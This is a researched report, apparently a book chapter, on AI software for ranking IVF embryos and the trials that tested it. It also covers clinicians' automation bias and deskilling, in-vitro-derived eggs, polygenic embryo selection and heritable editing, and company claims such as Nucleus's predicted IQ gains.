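*Towards Automation in IVF* (Cimadomo et al., 2023) compared the scores iDAScore gave embryos with the results of 808 transfers of embryos with normal chromosomes. In pairs where one embryo led to a birth and the other didn't, the program scored the successful one higher about 66% of the time, roughly as well as embryologists do. Most such pairs come from different patients. Clinics compare embryos from one couple, which tend to be more alike, so the program may be less accurate for them, much as polygenic scores can be less accurate between siblings.

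Accuracy also varies with the patient's age. By the same measure, Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, reports about 60% for women under 35 and 77% for women aged 43 or older. The software is therefore better at separating good embryos from bad ones for the older group, who usually have the fewest embryos to choose from.

### A trial in which the software chose

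Scientific American cites a 2023 review in which AI models predicted pregnancy with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 51% for embryologists. If that advantage held in clinics, letting software choose embryos should produce clearly more pregnancies. Illingworth and colleagues tested this at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Vitrolife paid for the trial, and its employees helped design it and write the report.

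The trial included 1,066 women under 42 who each had at least two early blastocysts on the fifth day. An embryologist first graded the embryos by a fixed set of rules and recorded a choice. A computer then randomly assigned each woman to a group. The clinic transferred the embryologist's choice in the control group and the embryo with the highest iDAScore in the other, even if the embryologist had chosen a different one. Neither the women nor their doctors knew which method the clinic had used until after the first transfer.

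This non-inferiority trial tested whether the software was worse than the old method by more than an agreed margin of five percentage points. In the software group, 46.5% of the women became pregnant, against 48.2% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better with the software. Because that range included losses of more than five points, the trial failed to show non-inferiority. Live birth rates were 39.8% in the software group and 43.5% in the control group, a difference that chance could also explain.

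The result doesn't show that the software is worse. The researchers compared the two methods' choices for 523 women, and the methods picked the same embryo for 344 of them, so they could lead to different results only for the remaining third. A gap of 1.7 points across the whole group would mean a gap of about 5 points within that third. Illingworth and colleagues estimate that if the true difference is 1.7 points, a trial would need about 7,800 women to show non-inferiority.

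The control group's pregnancy rate was also far higher than the 35.4% the researchers had expected. They suggest that the fixed grading rules and the extra attention patients get in a trial may have helped. If the rules did help, having embryologists follow a shared written procedure might give a clinic some of the consistency it wants from software.

Among women who had all their embryos frozen before the first transfer, 49.5% became pregnant in the software group, against 61.3% in the control group. These women had an average of 7.0 blastocysts on the fifth day, against 4.2 for those who had a fresh transfer, so the result counts against the idea that algorithms become more useful as the number of embryos grows. Illingworth and colleagues warn that the result may be due to chance, and they found no significant link between the number of blastocysts and the software's performance across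 the whole trial.

Ordinary clinical use is at the second or third of the five levels of delegation, because the software ranks the embryos or points to one and an embryologist confirms or changes the choice. The trial delegated more to the software. When its choice differed from the embryologist's, as it did for 179 women, the protocol required the clinic to transfer the software's choice. This was close to selection without review. The women had consented and an embryologist had looked at every embryo, but the embryologist's review could not change the outcome. Automatic selection in routine care is still speculative, though the trial suggests that the obstacles are not technical.

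### The trials that followed

Chang counts one other large randomised trial of AI embryo selection, called LOTUS. It tested Alife Health's software, which reads still images, in 442 participants at seven American clinics. The trial met its non-inferiority target for the pregnancy rate. Chang cautions that the results have appeared only in a conference report without peer review, and that the trial was too small to show an improvement.

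LOTUS also differed from the trial by Illingworth and colleagues in how it used software. Illingworth and colleagues tested software that replaced a person's choice, but LOTUS's registration, Alife Health's *Evaluation of the Alife Hera System as an Adjunctive Tool* (2022), describes the software as an aid to the embryologist. If the embryologists in LOTUS had ignored every score, the two groups should have done about equally well, and the trial could still have met its target. The registration also lists a further outcome, how often the software and the embryologist disagreed about the top embryo. That figure would help readers interpret the result, especially alongside a count of how often embryologists changed their minds.

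Femtech Insider reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared Alife's product, now called Embryo Predict. MedTech Spectrum's *Alife Health Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Embryo Assessment Tool* describes it as an adjunct and mentions a supporting multicentre randomised trial, presumably LOTUS. Femtech Insider cites research in which specialists disagreed about the top embryo in 34.6% of cases. In Illingworth and colleagues' trial, the software's choice differed from the embryologist's in 34.2% of cases. The studies involved different patients, but the figures suggest that an embryologist would disagree with the software about as often as with a colleague.

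Trials of time-lapse incubators have not found higher birth rates either. Queen Mary University of London's *Largest international trial of time-lapse imaging systems for embryo incubation and selection* reports no advantage over conventional methods. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Clinical outcomes among three embryo incubation and selection methods in the study* (2024) gives live birth rates of 33.7% when embryologists used the system's scores, 36.6% when they kept the embryos in undisturbed culture but graded them as usual, and 33.0% with a standard incubator and microscope. The differences were not statistically significant.

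### What a better order can change

Gleicher, Gayete-Lafuente and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why the hypothesis of embryo selection in IVF/ICSI must finally be reconsidered* that trials like these were bound to disappoint. They say that once a doctor has collected the eggs, the resulting embryos have a fixed combined chance of producing a birth. Ranking determines which embryo is transferred first, but if the couple eventually use them all, the order cannot change whether one of them succeeds.

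Suppose a couple have three embryos with 50%, 40% and 30% chances of leading to a birth, and each transfer is independent of the others. In any order, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so the couple have a 79% chance of a birth. If they transfer the embryos from best to worst, they will need an average of 1.8 transfers before they succeed or run out, compared with about 2.1 from worst to best. A good ranking therefore spares some couples a failed transfer and the wait for the next one.

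Even that benefit is uncertain. Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, cite a study that estimated a 6.1% shorter time to live birth with AI ranking. If couples need two transfers on average, this would save about one transfer for every eight couples. The estimate comes from a model, because nobody can observe how untransferred embryos would have fared. *Obstetric and perinatal outcomes from the follow up* (2026), which followed the pregnancies from an earlier trial of a selection algorithm, reports that recent trials show time-lapse monitoring doesn't shorten the time to pregnancy within a year.

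The argument in Gleicher and colleagues' opinion article depends on couples using every embryo, but Maresca and colleagues point out that couples often abandon treatment after one or more failures. A couple who stop after the first transfer gain a lot from having the best embryo transferred first. The argument also fails if the software affects which embryos the clinic keeps. In Illingworth and colleagues' trial, the laboratory could freeze an embryo with a high enough score even if its usual rules would have excluded it. The software group had an average of 4.8 frozen embryos, against 4.1 in the control group, although more of its members also had all their embryos frozen. A clinic that used low scores to discard embryos could reduce a couple's chance of ever having a child, so the cutoff for freezing may matter more than the order of transfer.

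The order also decides which child is born. A couple who want one baby and have two viable embryos will have a different child depending on which they transfer first. Polygenic ranking is meant to choose between possible children, and image-based software does so unintentionally. Image-based software may also favour one sex. *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model*, a 2025 study of iDAScore, found that the sex ratio was the only newborn outcome that differed significantly. In the trial by Illingworth and colleagues, 53.5% of babies in the software group were boys, against 58.6% in the control group, which was not a significant difference. Clinics that rely on such software should keep checking the sex ratio, because no individual couple could notice a shift.

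### Why clinics bought it anyway

According to Chang, the share of IVF professionals who use AI rose from 24.8% in 2022 to 53.2% in 2025. These figures cover any clinical use of AI, so they overstate the use of embryo ranking. Better birth rates cannot explain the rise, because nobody had shown that AI improved them. During the same period, the only published trial of deep-learning embryo selection failed to show that it was as good as standard assessment. ASRM recommends testing AI models under real conditions, preferably in a randomised trial.

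Saving time is a more plausible reason. In a substudy of 38 patients within their trial, Illingworth and colleagues found that choosing an embryo took an average of 21 seconds with iDAScore and 208 seconds by hand. (Dirican reports the 208 seconds as the time per embryo, but the researchers timed the whole choice for each patient.) A clinic with 1,000 patients a year would save about 52 hours, or less than two weeks of one person's work. That alone seems a modest return on an expensive incubator, although clinics may also value scores that don't vary between embryologists.

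Competition and marketing also contributed. In *Predicting Success in the Embryology Lab* (Geampana and Perrotta, 2021), staff at British clinics said that hype and rivalry between clinics had influenced their purchase of time-lapse equipment, though they said they didn't market it heavily or charge patients extra. US Fertility (2025), a large American group of clinics, announced its wider use of Alife's imaging and reporting platform as a way to engage patients and increase efficiency. The cover of *Revealing the potential* (2024), Vitrolife's brochure about the iDAScore trial, advertises "similar clinical pregnancy and live birth rates". The observed rates were fairly close, but the cover does not mention that the trial could not rule out a loss of more than seven percentage points.

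This evidence doesn't show how much each reason counted, but it does show that clinics can adopt a ranking system before anyone has established that it improves the result patients care about most. With image-based software, clinics can see within a year whether a baby is born. Confirming that a polygenic index lowers the risk of dementia would take most of a lifetime.

### When advice becomes the decision

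Geampana and Perrotta spent 230 hours observing five NHS fertility clinics in England between 2017 and 2019, and interviewed 25 members of staff. The embryologists did not always follow the scores. At one clinic, an embryologist had to choose between two embryos, one scored 70 and the other 65, and judging by eye, she preferred the one with 65. When she looked at the table behind the scores, she saw some events marked in red because they had happened outside the expected times, and she suspected that a colleague had entered a time wrongly.

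Her reaction makes sense given how the tools worked. An embryologist had to watch each video and mark when the cells divided and when later stages began, and the software calculated a score from those times. The staff at this clinic had also decided how much each event should count. They knew where human judgement had gone into the score, and therefore where to look for a mistake. One senior embryologist elsewhere said of the algorithm, "I don't really trust it that much". But she added that it rarely gave a high score to an embryo she thought was poor, so her distrust seldom affected which embryo was chosen.

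Newer programs such as iDAScore work directly from the video. This removes the tedious marking of times and the disagreements that came with it, but also the table of events that let embryologists question a score. Researchers can produce heat maps of the parts of an image that most affected the result, but Illingworth and colleagues say the clinical value of these maps needs further study. The scepticism that Geampana and Perrotta found may therefore not carry over to today's software, or to younger embryologists who have always had a score on the screen.

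Patients had little part in this. The clinics usually gave them the traditional grade and seldom discussed the software's score, because staff thought it would confuse patients. Some staff also worried that patients who received the videos would seek a second opinion. Patients can now ask a chatbot for one, but it may not be reliable. The European Medical Journal's *AI in Embryology* describes a study of 151 transfers in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all had limited ability to predict a live birth from pictures.

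*Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice* (Mrugacz, Mospinek and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Fitz and colleagues in which embryologists chose more embryos with a high potential to implant when AI helped them. That improvement doesn't rule out automation bias, the tendency to follow software even when it is wrong. If the software is usually right, people who always follow it will do well on average and still repeat all its mistakes. Maresca and colleagues name this as a risk in embryo selection but don't measure it.

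Researchers in other fields of medicine have measured how AI suggestions affect clinicians' judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists answered correctly about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The drop was smaller but still large for the most experienced group, from 82% to about 46%.

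People can also lose skill when they work with AI regularly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the study can't prove that AI caused the fall.

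Embryologists might be more or less susceptible than radiologists, but their mistakes would be harder to detect. A biopsy can show that a radiologist missed a tumour. When a transfer fails, the cause may be the embryo, the womb or chance, and nobody learns whether the second-ranked embryo would have succeeded. An embryologist who follows a bad ranking may therefore never learn to distrust it.

### Robots in the laboratory

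Robots matter to delegation when they remove a step where a person examines a choice. Dirican describes a pilot study with 11 patients at a clinic in Guadalajara, Mexico, in which automated systems prepared the sperm, handled the eggs, selected a sperm for each egg and injected it. An embryologist normally picks the sperm by eye. The chosen sperm supplies half of the future child's DNA, but its appearance reveals little about which genes it carries, so automating the choice takes away less deliberate control than it might seem.

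The systems did worse than staff working manually, fertilising 64% of eggs compared with 81% in the same group of patients. Of the fertilised eggs, 42% became usable blastocysts, compared with 60% for staff. Twelve transfers led to five births. The developer ran and sponsored the study, staff supervised the machines, and most of the patients used donor eggs, so these results are weak evidence of how the systems would perform in ordinary IVF.

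The company behind it, Conceivable Life Sciences, is aiming for a laboratory that takes in eggs and sperm and delivers a thawed embryo ready for transfer, with embryologists supervising and handling exceptions. Dirican contrasts this with the tools doctors use elsewhere in IVF, which offer advice and leave the decision to the doctor. If such a laboratory included a ranking program and its supervisors stepped in only when an alarm sounded, the doctor might receive one embryo that no person had compared with the others. This is a plausible extension of the company's plan, but no clinic in the published evidence works this way.

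### How to tell whether dependence is growing

The simplest measurement is the override rate, the share of cases in which an embryologist rejects the software's first choice. On its own, a low rate could mean either that embryologists agree with the software or that they have stopped checking its choices.

Clinics could separate these by asking embryologists to record a choice before they see the scores, as Illingworth and colleagues did. Suppose the embryologists at one clinic initially pick a different embryo from the software in 34% of cases, but override it in only 4% once they see its ranking. The software has changed the choice for 30% of patients. That might be good or bad for those patients, but the clinic would know how many decisions it had handed over. If the override rate fell while initial disagreement stayed the same, the embryologists would be deferring more. If both fell,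 they might be learning from the software or starting to judge embryos the way it does.

It would also be useful to measure how well embryologists do when the system is wrong. A clinic can't give false scores to real patients, but it could take old cases with known transfer outcomes and attach misleading scores to some of them. Geampana and Perrotta describe an external quality scheme that already sends British laboratories time-lapse videos to assess, and its organisers could add such cases. The exercise should include obvious errors, such as a high score for an embryo that has stopped developing, because an embryologist who misses those is probably no longer checking at all.

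Finally, embryologists could regularly grade a set of embryos without any software and compare the results with their earlier ones. New staff would need to be tested before they start using scores, or nobody could tell later whether they had lost a skill or never acquired it. Clinics should also repeat the tests after software updates, because embryologists who had learned when to distrust the old version might have to learn again. Illingworth and colleagues tested version 1.2 of iDAScore, for example, but Chang lists version 2 among the products for clinics in 2026.

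## When there are too many embryos or variants for a person to compare

IVF rarely produces more than a handful of embryos, so an embryologist who distrusts a score can look at the other embryos, and a couple can read a whole polygenic report. Software is convenient for them, but they would need it to choose among a thousand embryos, which IVG might one day supply, or to choose which of many genetic variants to change, as heritable editing would require. No clinic offers IVG or heritable editing. Usable human eggs from IVG are a plausible extension of current research, but a couple with a thousand embryos and a child with hundreds of edited variants are both speculative.

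### Eggs from skin and blood

The usual plan for IVG is to turn skin or blood cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into any tissue, then turn these into egg precursors and mature them among cells that imitate an ovary. This works in mice. Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan grew functional mouse eggs from stem cells in 2016, as Azvolinsky reported in *From Stem Cell to Oocyte In a Dish*. The group later made eggs from a male mouse's cells, and Scientific American's *Mice with Two Fathers* describes the resulting pups. Mitinori Saitou did the equivalent for mouse sperm, according to the National Academies' *In Vitro–Derived Human Gametes as a Reproductive Technology* (2023).

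Human cells have proved harder. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor's egg and made it discard one set of chromosomes, as a maturing egg does. Nanowerk (2025) reports that the team made 82 functional eggs this way and fertilised them. In a natural egg, matching chromosomes first pair up and swap segments, which probably depends on factors missing from this method, according to *Scientists create human eggs from skin cells in major infertility breakthrough*. Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone* reports that the researchers expect to need at least another decade. The method might help a woman who has no usable eggs of her own, but it could not supply thousands of eggs, because it uses up a donor egg each time.

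Growing eggs from stem cells could produce more embryos than a person can compare. In July 2026 the American company Conception announced that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and grown human primary oocytes from them inside laboratory-made "mini-ovaries" (Langtree, 2026, *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells*). A primary oocyte is an immature egg that still has to grow and halve its number of chromosomes before sperm can fertilise it. The claim is the company's own, and Hayashi and Saitou were sceptical of its earlier claims when NPR interviewed them in 2023. However, BioEdge's *Japanese scientists foresee artificial eggs and sperm in next decade* (2025) gives Hayashi's estimate for artificial eggs and sperm as five to ten years, which is close to the date that Greely's 2016 forecast implied.

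A thousand embryos would take many more eggs than that. In the IVF cohort described earlier, 13.4 eggs yielded an average of 4.1 embryos to test, about half of them with normal chromosomes. If laboratory-made eggs did equally well, a couple would need about 3,300 of them to have 1,000 embryos to test, and about twice as many to have 1,000 with normal chromosomes. Suter adds that clinics already struggle to store abandoned embryos and that many people would object to destroying thousands. The late law professor John Robertson pointed out to her that mechanised fertilisation and mass sequencing could each delay the process. IVG could therefore succeed as a fertility treatment without giving anyone too many embryos to compare.

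### What a thousand embryos would buy

If a couple did have 1,000 embryos, the formula for the expected gain from picking the top one would still apply, and only the term for the number of embryos would change. The table uses an R² of 0.10, as before, and assumes the couple receive 20 disease risk estimates for each embryo.

| Embryos | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Risk figures to read | Possible pairs to compare |
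|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 200 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 2,000 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 20,000 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 200,000 | 49,995,000 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten roughly doubles the expected gain, but gives the couple a hundred times as much information to read. For height, the gain would rise from about one inch to a little over two.

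The extra embryos still have some value. For a disease with a 30% lifetime risk, choosing the best of 1,000 embryos lowers the risk to about 10%, compared with about 21% for the best of five. Failed transfers also matter less when there are more embryos. If each embryo has a 40% chance of being born, the expected gain falls from 0.72 to about 0.66 with 1,000 embryos, but by more than half with five.

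Improving the score would help more than adding embryos. Doubling R² to 0.20 would raise every gain in the table by 41%. With the old score, a couple with 1,000 embryos would need about 250,000 to get the same improvement. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) cite calculations that shifting a trait by one standard deviation would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple, which they consider infeasible.

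Suter quotes a different figure of 10,000 embryos, from a paper by Hannah Bourne and colleagues, for a 99.99% chance of finding one with a particular genotype at 15 places in the genome. That is too low unless the parents' own genotypes make the wanted one unusually likely. If an embryo has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the wanted genotype at each place, independently of the others, only one embryo in 32,768 will match at all 15. Ten thousand embryos would then give about a 26% chance of a match, and a 99.99% chance would take about 300,000. The quoted figure would be about right for ten such places, or for 15 if every embryo were certain to inherit the wanted genotype at five of them.

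### Does too much choice paralyse people?

Suter argues that before reading any results, parents would have to learn what the tests can report. She cites an estimate that genetic counselling for genome sequencing would take two to six hours over several sessions, even without any non-medical traits. Parents would then have to decide which results they wanted, and people are often bad at predicting this. Many people with a family history of Huntington's disease said they would take a genetic test for it, but far fewer did so once one existed.

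Parents would then have to compare the embryos. In one of Suter's examples, an embryo has raised risks of coronary artery disease, colon cancer and type 1 diabetes but lower risks of schizophrenia, asthma, and breast and ovarian cancer. Another has raised risks of bipolar disorder, cataracts, autism and breast cancer but lower risks of leukaemia, Parkinson's disease and lung cancer. She thinks that even these two are hard to compare, and that hundreds of such profiles could leave parents unable to choose, or less satisfied with whatever they chose. She worries that parents might take out their dissatisfaction on the child, whom they had expected to live up to a profile.

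Psychologists call this choice overload, and the evidence Suter cites for it comes largely from shopping and online dating. In the best-known experiment, published by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in 2000, shoppers at a Californian grocery passed a tasting stall with either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display drew more people, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

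Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with wide variation between studies. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman examined this variation and found that large assortments do cause problems under some conditions, such as when the options are complex, the task is difficult and people do not know beforehand what they prefer.

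A choice between embryos meets all of those conditions, so the average of zero is not very reassuring. But these experiments mostly involved consumer goods and a few dozen options at most, and no couple has faced a thousand embryos. Couples have also paid for treatment and want a child, so if the choice overwhelmed them, they would be more likely to take the top embryo on the clinic's list than to leave with nothing, as a shopper can. Researchers could test this now by giving prospective parents made-up reports on 5, 20 or 100 embryos, with and without a ranking, and asking them to explain their choice.

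Even if choice overload isn't real, reading a thousand embryo profiles at two minutes each would take 33 hours, and by the end nobody would remember the first hundred. But only couples who insist on comparing all thousand need software. A couple with 20 embryos could read the reports over a weekend, and their expected gain would be 0.42 standard deviations, more than half of what they would get from 1,000.

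Another compromise would have the software cut the thousand embryos to five and let the parents discuss those in the ordinary way. If they then chose for reasons unrelated to the index, their expected gain would be about 0.64 instead of 0.72, a small loss in return for a decision they could explain. But they would never see the other 995 embryos. A couple who cared most about schizophrenia might have preferred the embryo ranked 40th, and comparing the five finalists would not show them that the index had given schizophrenia too little weight. They would need to set the weights before the software made its cut, or ask to see how the shortlist changed under different weights.

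### From choosing embryos to choosing variants

Selection can use only the variants that the parents already carry. Heritable editing could add a protective variant that neither parent has, and a person or a program would have to list the changes to make. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that the law in 70 countries treats heritable editing as too dangerous.

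Visscher and colleagues modelled what editing the variants on such a list might achieve. For each disease they took the variants with the strongest known associations, assumed that each one causes the difference in risk, and calculated how common the disease would be among people with up to ten of them edited. Type 2 diabetes fell from 10% to 0.2%, schizophrenia from 1% to 0.1%, Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and major depression from 15% to 9%. Picking the best of 1,000 embryos using a predictor with an R² of 0.10 would lower a 10% diabetes risk only to about 2%. Editing does so much better in the model because some protective variants are rare. Nearly everyone has two copies of the riskier version, so most couples would have no embryo with the protective version to select, whereas editing replaces both copies.

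The paper describes polygenic editing as speculative, and suggests that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants may be about 30 years away. In a commentary published alongside it in *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell argue that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits. Visscher and colleagues also list many reasons why the real effects would be smaller than they calculated, or harmful. The most basic is that their calculations assume the associated variants are the causal ones.

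### Finding the variant that matters

A polygenic score can use a harmless variant as a marker for a harmful one nearby, because an embryo that inherits one usually inherits the other. If a laboratory edits only the marker, the embryo's risk does not change. A list of variants that works very well for ranking embryos could therefore be useless for deciding what to edit.

Statistical software can narrow down the candidates by comparing people who carry some of the neighbouring variants but not others. Large and genetically diverse studies include more of these people. The software usually gives each variant a probability of being causal. Suppose it finds one variant with an 80% chance of being causal in each of ten regions. On average, eight of the ten edits would change a causal variant, and the chance that all ten would is 11%. When Visscher and colleagues assumed that the two top-ranked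 variants for coronary artery disease were wrong, the modelled reduction in prevalence from ten edits fell from 32-fold to less than tenfold.

AI models can help at this stage by predicting what a DNA change does inside a cell. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts, among other things, how active its genes are in various tissues and how cells cut and join the RNA copied from them. A researcher runs it with and without the change and compares the results. If the model predicts that one of 30 neighbouring variants switches off a gene in the liver and the other 29 do nothing, that variant becomes the leading candidate to explain the region's association with cholesterol levels.

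Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned to predict the next letter of DNA from the genomes of a vast range of species. It can therefore measure how far a change departs from what evolution has tended to keep. The institute reported that the model distinguished harmful from harmless variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1 with over 90% accuracy.

These abilities are useful, but neither model predicts whether a child will develop diabetes at 55. DeepMind cautioned at AlphaGenome's release that it had not designed or validated the model for predictions about personal genomes, and that diseases also depend on development and environment, which the model does not cover. Evo 2 learns from the traces of natural selection, which are likely to be faint for illnesses that strike after people have had their children. BRCA1 is also a favourable test, because a single broken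 copy can greatly raise a woman's risk of cancer, while most variants in a polygenic score have tiny effects and lie outside genes. A better successor could considerably shorten the list of variants that might cause a disease without showing how much each edit would change a person's risk.

A correctly identified variant can have other effects too. Visscher and colleagues' most effective edit for Alzheimer's disease changes the ε4 version of the APOE gene to ε2. A minority of people with two copies of ε2 develop a disorder that raises their cholesterol and triglycerides. Doctors know about this because many people carry ε2. For less-studied variants, the side effects might appear only in a particular tissue, or only before birth, and software that ranked edits by their benefit for one disease would not account for them. To do so, it would need a weight for every other effect, so its list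 of edits would depend on value judgements, as a composite index does.

### What researchers have done in embryos

The editing itself is much further behind. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts so badly that they can lose whole chromosomes. Base editors nick only one strand and change a single letter. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) describes using a base editor at two sites at once: PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin. The work came from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, and three of the researchers are at Genomic Prediction, the embryo-screening company. The team chose these genes because they were already well studied in other cells, not as targets for treatment.

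In 25 cells from 15 embryos, the editor made the intended change to both copies of PCSK9 in 76% of cells, of HBG1 in 52% and of HBG2 in 68%. These embryos received the editor as RNA, and none of the 19 embryos treated that way at the one-cell stage developed past the first few divisions. When the team injected the editor as a protein at the same stage, 8 of 25 embryos reached the later stages of development before implantation. But seven of the nine embryos whose cells the team examined one by one were mosaics at PCSK9, with different edits in different cells.

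The preprint reported no large deletions, and news outlets wrote of "startling precision". The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, quoted that phrase with disapproval in *Off Target* and objected that publicity before peer review could make the technology look safer than the evidence supported. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that she had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier but that the new work restored the possibility.

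The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* on 9 September, was less reassuring. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, large deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR, and the editor also changed DNA at unintended sites. The new title, as cited in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026), no longer includes the phrase "without chromosomal alterations". Egli now says that nobody can use the technique safely in the clinic. The main safety finding changed within about three months, in a study of only three genes that a whole laboratory was examining.

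### What a reviewer could check

A clinic might promise that a geneticist would approve every list of edits before use. The value of that promise depends on the length of the list. The table is based on the assumption that each edit succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Edits | Pairs of edits that might interact | Chance that all succeed, if each has a 95% chance | Chance that all succeed, if each has a 99.9% chance |
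|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 45 | 60% | 99% |
| 500 | 124,750 | about 1 in 140 billion | 61% |

With one edit, the reviewer can read most of what researchers know about the variant and look at the health of people who already carry it. For PCSK9, good evidence shows that natural variants that disable the gene lower cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. But the exact change that Jerabek and colleagues made is not known to occur naturally, so a reviewer would have to reason by analogy with the natural variants. The reviewer also could not confirm from a biopsy that the rest of the embryo carried the same edit. Madhyamam's *Scientists say lab-grown sperm and eggs just a few years away* lists editing stem cells before making embryos from them among the more controversial uses of IVG. This might solve the biopsy problem, because a colony of identical stem cells would provide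 plenty of DNA to check before anyone made an egg.

A specialist could still study ten edits individually, spending a week on each, and reject any whose side effects looked worrying. Their combined effect is harder to judge. Visscher and colleagues estimate that one person in two billion naturally has all ten of the protective variants in their Alzheimer's example, so there may be only a handful of such people alive, and nobody knows who they are. The specialist would have to assume that the effects of the variants simply add up. Studies of common variants mostly support this assumption, but they would miss a harmful interaction between variants that rarely occur together.

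Reviewing 500 edits at a week each would take nearly ten years. The reviewer could check a random sample instead, but if 25 of the 500 were mistakes, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 35% of the time. Examining the software would be more useful. The reviewer could check whether its past predictions held up in cell experiments and whether retraining it on different data changes the list much. A reviewer who did this well would have grounds for trusting the software in general, but would still be approving a list that no one had read. Although a person would formally make the decision, this is close to letting the software select the edits without review.

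Parents and reviewers could avoid much of this by settling for a shorter list. In Visscher and colleagues' model, the APOE edit alone lowers the prevalence of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to 2.9%, nearly half the reduction from ten edits. Choosing an embryo without ε4 lowers it to 3.2% with no editing, and a couple can discuss that choice in one appointment. Few other common diseases have a single variant with such a large effect, so for most of them, a list short enough to read would lose more of the modelled benefit.

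## Why parents, clinics, companies and states would hand over the choice

A couple with five embryos can read every report themselves, so they don't need software to choose for them. If they let it choose anyway, it will be because they find that easier or safer, or because someone else profits from it. Incentives to test more embryos are more common than incentives to stop weighing the results, and some people with these incentives also have reasons to keep the decision formally with the parents.

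### What the companies sell

NPR reported in May 2026 that Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ. Nucleus adds eye and hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Genomic Prediction also limits itself to health risks. It once offered a score for intellectual disability but dropped it after a controversy, according to Pulitzer Center's *Should Human Life Be Optimized?* (2025), a New York Times opinion article. However, Astral Codex Ten reports that Genomic Prediction's customers can forward their embryos' raw data to Nucleus, which then predicts IQ and other traits. One company's decision to predict only health risks therefore does little to limit what parents can find out.

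Companies charge very different prices for screening embryos. Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo in mid-2025, on top of about $20,000 for a round of IVF, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Inside the Silicon Valley Push to Breed Super Babies*. To Vima's *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»* (2025) gives Nucleus's price as $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, so Nucleus was cheaper than Orchid for anyone with four to 20 embryos. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Herasight charged up to $50,000.

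Reliable customer numbers are scarce. Genomic Prediction's chief scientific officer told the Times that by January 2025 the company had scored more than 1,600 embryos for roughly 420 clients, or just under four each. Orchid had partnerships with at least 40 clinics. Nucleus Genomics claims a waiting list of more than 3,000 patients in *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network*, but people on a waiting list have not yet chosen an embryo. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said that an advertising campaign had raised sales by 1,700%, which could mean, for example, a rise from ten orders a month to 180. According to To Vima, he couldn't say whether any couple had yet used the service to choose a child.

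The company's trait selection is also available at fewer clinics than the size of its network suggests. In a press release, Nucleus Genomics mentions a rollout across more than 160 clinics in India and the Middle East. Its Indian partner, Indira IVF, runs more than 160 centres and performed nearly 42,000 IVF cycles in its last financial year. But in another release, Nucleus says the Indian service leaves out traits and the embryo's sex to comply with national rules.

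### The 14 IQ points

In September 2026 Nucleus launched Vitruvian, a set of 35 prediction models described in MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). Sadeghi announced that it could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", although the software doesn't change DNA. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) traces the number to the company's technical paper, where 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Couples who skip the test get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one, so the paper puts the benefit at half the gap, or about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

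The halved figures are consistent with the usual formula for the expected gain. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, which under the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five. Both figures assume that every embryo could become a child. If each had a 40% chance, as in the comparison by Klausner and colleagues, the gain would shrink to about 4.6 points for ten embryos and 2.5 for five. The 19% also includes an adjustment for the unreliability of the underlying test of verbal and numerical reasoning, which volunteers took for the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

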